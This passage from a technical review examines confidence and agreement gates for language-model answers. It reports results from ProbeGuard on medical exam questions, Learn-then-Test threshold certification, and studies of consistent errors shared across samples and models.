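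Coding agents can also provide an early signal without stating any confidence. In *GRUET*, Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026) sampled several lines of reasoning at each turn, merged steps with the same meaning and measured how much the remaining steps branched. Across nine models and five benchmarks, this score had an average AUROC of 0.66 from the first turn alone and 0.75 when averaged over all turns. Verbal confidence averaged over all turns reached only 0.56. A gate based on branching could therefore act before the agent's first command, though it would require a few extra samples.

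A confidence check midway through a task can also be useful even if it doesn't predict the final outcome. An agent only has to notice that a request omits a size or colour to ask for it. Zhang and colleagues' method improved results on ALFWorld and WebShop by replacing individual actions, and those gains don't depend on whether early confidence predicts success.

Lin and colleagues distinguish the risk of failure from the benefit of intervening. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may put a task at equal risk, but the agent can undo only the first, by closing the file. Restarting works for web searches because reading a page changes nothing. If the agent cannot undo an action, the check has to come before it. Confidence at that point may be a poor guide, so a designer may need to check every such action instead of only those with low confidence.

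## When every sampled answer is wrong in the same way: a medical case

Agreement among repeated runs shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be false. This is the main objection to every gate that compares answers with one another. A stricter threshold does not catch consistent errors, such as those of the HotpotQA agents described earlier, because those errors already have the highest possible agreement score.

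Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried to catch such errors in medicine, where they can do serious harm. Their system, ProbeGuard, examines the reasons behind a unanimous vote and then challenges it with contrary evidence.

### Eight matching answers

ProbeGuard builds on an existing system that answers multiple-choice questions in rounds. In each round, a language model answers the question eight times at temperature 0.7 and explains each answer. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for the disputed points, and the model answers again with the results in its prompt. The system stops when all eight answers match, or after eight rounds. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

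On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched in the first round on 746 questions, 59% of the total. The shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). Answers agreed on early were still more reliable than those that took until the fourth round, of which 58.2% were wrong. But all 746 first-round answers have an agreement score of 1.0 and a semantic entropy of zero, so neither score can separate the 100 wrong answers from the 646 right ones.

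Unanimous votes were less reliable on harder questions. They were wrong 22.3% of the time on MedMCQA, another set of medical questions. On the expert-level MedXpertQA, a gate that released an answer only when all eight matched would have released answers to 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those answers would have been wrong.

### Two checks on a unanimous vote

The first check compares the reasons. Wang and colleagues expected answers based on knowledge to cite the same mechanism, and answers based on a shared error to come with eight different justifications. A program extracts the conclusion of each explanation, and a classifier estimates the probability eᵢⱼ that conclusion i entails conclusion j. The score is

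RSE = average over all pairs i < j of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ).

Eight explanations form 28 pairs. If one conclusion entails another with probability 0.9 but the reverse probability is only 0.3, the pair counts as 0.3. (RSE stands for "rationale semantic entropy", but unlike an entropy it rises with agreement.)

The second check looks for counter-evidence. The model writes two to four search queries meant to undermine the shared answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers N = 8 more times with the documents in its prompt, along with an instruction to reconsider but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The keep rate is

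κ = (number of new answers that keep the original choice)/N.

To combine the checks, ProbeGuard puts both scores on a common scale and adds them.

One question described a patient who developed pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The search for counter-evidence brought up infections caught in hospital, and all eight new answers named the correct bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*. The first check, which compares the reasons given for each answer, would probably have missed this error because all eight original explanations relied on the same mistaken assumption.

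The documents caused the answers to change. When the researchers gave the instruction to reconsider without any documents, none of the 746 votes flipped, meaning that the majority of the new answers always matched the original choice. With unrelated documents, only 1.0% of the wrong votes flipped.

Across three benchmarks, counter-evidence flipped 14.0–26.5% of wrong votes and 3.3–5.5% of right ones. Wrong votes were several times more likely to flip, but most did not. On MedQA, more right votes flipped than wrong ones, about 27 compared with 14, because right votes are far more numerous. Withholding all 41 would lower the error rate among unanimous answers only from 13.4% to 12.2%. Adopting the new answers would be worse than doing nothing, since it would correct at most 14 answers and make 27 right ones wrong.

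The keep rate is more informative than a simple flip because it also counts votes that partly split. The table compares scores on only the unanimous votes in MedQA.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the answers | 0.5 |
| Support among the reasons (RSE) | 0.587 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.599 |
| P(True) | 0.602 |
| Keep rate | 0.642 |
| Log-probability of the text | 0.680 |
| RSE and keep rate | 0.685 |
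| RSE, keep rate and log-probability | 0.730 |

Log-probability did about as well as the two checks together and needs no further model calls. The search for counter-evidence added a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds needed to answer it. But log-probability is useful only after the system has separated out the questions with unanimous votes, because its AUROC over all MedQA questions was 0.400, worse than guessing.

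The paper's main result also covers all MedQA questions, where the AUROC rises from 0.512 to 0.696. The 0.512 is for agreement in the final round, which is complete whenever the system stops early, so it was bound to be uninformative. Agreement in the first round scores 0.677, and the entropy of the first-round answers scores 0.681. The 0.696 comes from a classifier trained on 34 features of the system's log, which do not include the keep rate. Without the features based on the reasons, the classifier scores 0.682. Examining the reasons therefore helps, but most of the apparent gain comes from measuring agreement in the first round rather than the last.

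### Testing a threshold with Learn-then-Test

Wang and colleagues chose their threshold with a procedure that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, introduced. Unlike the simple conformal rule described earlier, Learn-then-Test can limit selective risk. The version in ProbeGuard works as follows:

1. For each candidate threshold, start from the assumption that its selective risk exceeds the limit α.
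2. Count the n graded answers that the threshold would release and the E wrong ones among them.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing E or fewer errors if each answer had probability α of being wrong: p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E).
4. Accept the threshold if p ≤ δ/m, where m is the number of thresholds tested and δ is the chance of failure the designer will tolerate.
5. Use the accepted threshold that releases the most answers.

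Dividing δ by m corrects for the extra chances of a lucky result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold has a true selective risk of at most α.

Suppose a designer has 200 graded unanimous votes, 27 of them wrong, and tests three thresholds with α = 15% and δ = 5%. Each p-value must then be at most 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

| Votes released | Wrong | Observed risk | p | Accepted? |
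|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7.0% | 0.012 | Yes |
| 150 | 14 | 9.3% | 0.029 | No |
| 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 0.32 | No |

All three observed risks are below 15%, but only the first is low enough to rule out luck. Wang and colleagues tested 20 thresholds in each of two groups, so a threshold needed a p-value of at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125, to pass. A threshold that released 100 graded answers could therefore have at most four errors.

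One group contained the votes that were unanimous at once, and the other contained those that became unanimous later. If the eight never agreed, the system withheld the answer. The two groups have different error rates and need different scores. When the researchers tested thresholds on all the questions together, the procedure accepted none.

### What the certified threshold achieved

The researchers repeatedly used half of the questions to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. With a 15% limit, the system released 55.3% of MedQA's first-round unanimous votes on average, and 9.0% of the released answers were wrong. Scaled to all 746 votes, the result is:

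| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Release every unanimous vote | 646 | 100 |
| ProbeGuard | 375 | 37 |
| Same number withheld at random | 357 | 55 |

ProbeGuard gives 18 fewer wrong answers than random withholding would, so the checks help. But it withholds 271 right answers along with 63 wrong ones. Under the rule from the first section, that is worthwhile if a mistake does about 4 to 10 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

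Only 13.4% of the unanimous votes were wrong, so releasing all of them would have met the 15% limit. But with about 373 graded votes, the procedure could have certified this only if fewer than 10% of them were wrong. Much of the withholding therefore happened because there were few graded questions. With a larger calibration set, the system released 89% of the unanimous votes at the same limit.

A 10% limit tests the checks properly, because the system has to remove some errors to meet it. With the original calibration data, the procedure could not certify any threshold at this limit. With the larger calibration set, it released 22% of the unanimous votes, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong, so the checks can find a small, safer subset.

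The guarantee also covers only the group's average error rate. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the released answers were wrong, above the 15% limit, though this figure comes from only 42 unanimous votes. A hospital might therefore need separate thresholds for some specialties.

### Consistent errors in stronger models

ProbeGuard's experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. When the only errors in the test were consistent ones, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary between samples and these errors do not.

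*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* gives figures for some stronger models on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The table shows what would happen if a gate released the majority answer whenever at least 80% of the samples agreed. Its figures are per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | No gate: right / wrong | Gate: right / wrong | Same number withheld at random: right / wrong |
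|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52 / 48 | 40 / 22 | 32 / 30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 58 / 42 | 42 / 17 | 34 / 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 40 / 37 | 37 / 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58 / 42 | 56 / 32 | 51 / 37 |

GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than its smaller version did but was no more accurate, so the gate let through 37 of GPT-4.1's 52 wrong answers. GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the questions for every student who ran it. The Claude figures come from only 48 questions with ten samples each.

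Some of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When the audit shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 56% of questions. Shuffling the options between samples would therefore expose some of the false agreement. A few of the apparent errors may actually be mistakes in the answer key.

Results on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) are much more favourable to agreement gates. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five answers to each of 1,037 questions. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 of them, and a majority vote corrected 18 of these errors without making any right answers wrong. Across GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the vote corrected 45 of 83 errors. So more than half of the first-answer errors did not recur in all five answers, although Ku writes that these models typically repeat a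 wrong answer all five times. A gate that required five matching answers would have released 93% of GPT-5's answers, with at most ten errors among them.

An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so many errors may be slips that vary from run to run. A GPQA question often depends on specialist knowledge, and a model that lacks it may choose the same plausible wrong option each time. The models tested on LSAT questions also reasoned before answering, while GPT-4.1 did not. The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, and neither study includes the leading models of late 2026.

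### Asking a different model

A model from another developer may not repeat the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong. They used this difference to build a detector in which a second model processes the first model's answer, and classifiers trained on both models' internal states predict whether the answer is right. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the detector achieved an AUROC of 0.81–0.93 on consistent errors, compared with 0.75–0.86 using only the first model's internal state. The method requires labelled examples and access to both models' internals.

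Simply comparing the two models' answers is less reliable, especially on multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50–71% of the time, compared with 27–38% expected by chance. The published counts imply that when the two models agreed, they were wrong between about a fifth and just under half of the time.

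Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

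*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs of models that judged whether fixed claims were true. The earlier formula for two correlated steps gives the chance that both models accept a false claim, if each model's error rate replaces a step's chance of success. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the lower correlation reduces the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one model with a checker that accepts 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one from a different family. In the experiments, choosing a different family made little difference. Shared errors went from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method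 of reading the models' internal states, and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of problems from the MATH benchmark. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of the problems, so no vote among their answers could be right on those. A gate could still withhold an answer if the models gave different wrong answers, but the 5.2% figure does not measure how often they did.

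### Errors that come from the supplied text

A consistent error can also come from the prompt. Many systems retrieve documents and tell the model to use them, so one false passage can affect every sample. Zhou, Medina and Chawla tested this with 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2026). They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct one and 15 with the false one.

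Without a passage, the share of right answers varied widely from question to question. Most questions got nearly all right answers with the correct passage and nearly all wrong answers with the false one. On questions that a model usually got right on its own but usually wrong after reading the false passage, an uncertainty score based on the model's raw token scores stayed low or even fell.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla did not report whether the wrong answers matched one another. They probably often did, since the model read the same false claim before each answer, and an agreement gate would release wrong answers that match. Asking the question again without the passage could reveal the conflict, though not which answer is right. ProbeGuard faces the same risk, because the documents it retrieves to challenge a vote can also lead the model to abandon a right answer.

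### The reply that these gates target confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only for confabulations. They state that it "does not guarantee factuality" and argue that consistent errors need separate treatment.

This is a fair defence of the method, since filtering out confabulations leaves users with fewer wrong answers even if other kinds of error get through. On the LSAT, requiring five matching answers would have removed at least 18 of GPT-5's 28 errors.

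It is a weaker defence of releasing answers on agreement alone. The gate has to release or withhold every answer, whatever kind of error it may contain, and users may assume that a released answer has passed a check. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians who saw wrong suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. A gate loses some of its benefit if it makes people trust the remaining errors more.

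The defence also depends on how many errors are confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that a large share are, but they studied models from 2023. On GPQA, about 70% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers came with at least 80% agreement, so a gate aimed at confabulation misses most of the wrong answers there. A developer can measure this by grading a sample of the answers that pass with full agreement. If many of them are wrong, drawing more samples will help only with the less stable errors. A wrong answer that a model gives 90% of the time will appear in all of eight samples 43% of the time, but in all of twenty samples only 12% of the time. A wrong answer that the model always gives will pass no matter how many samples the system draws.

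Methods for treating consistent errors separately are also at an early stage. ProbeGuard's search for counter-evidence left 86 of the 100 wrong MedQA votes unchanged. Tan and colleagues' detector ranks consistent errors better, but they did not test how many correct answers a gate based on it would withhold.
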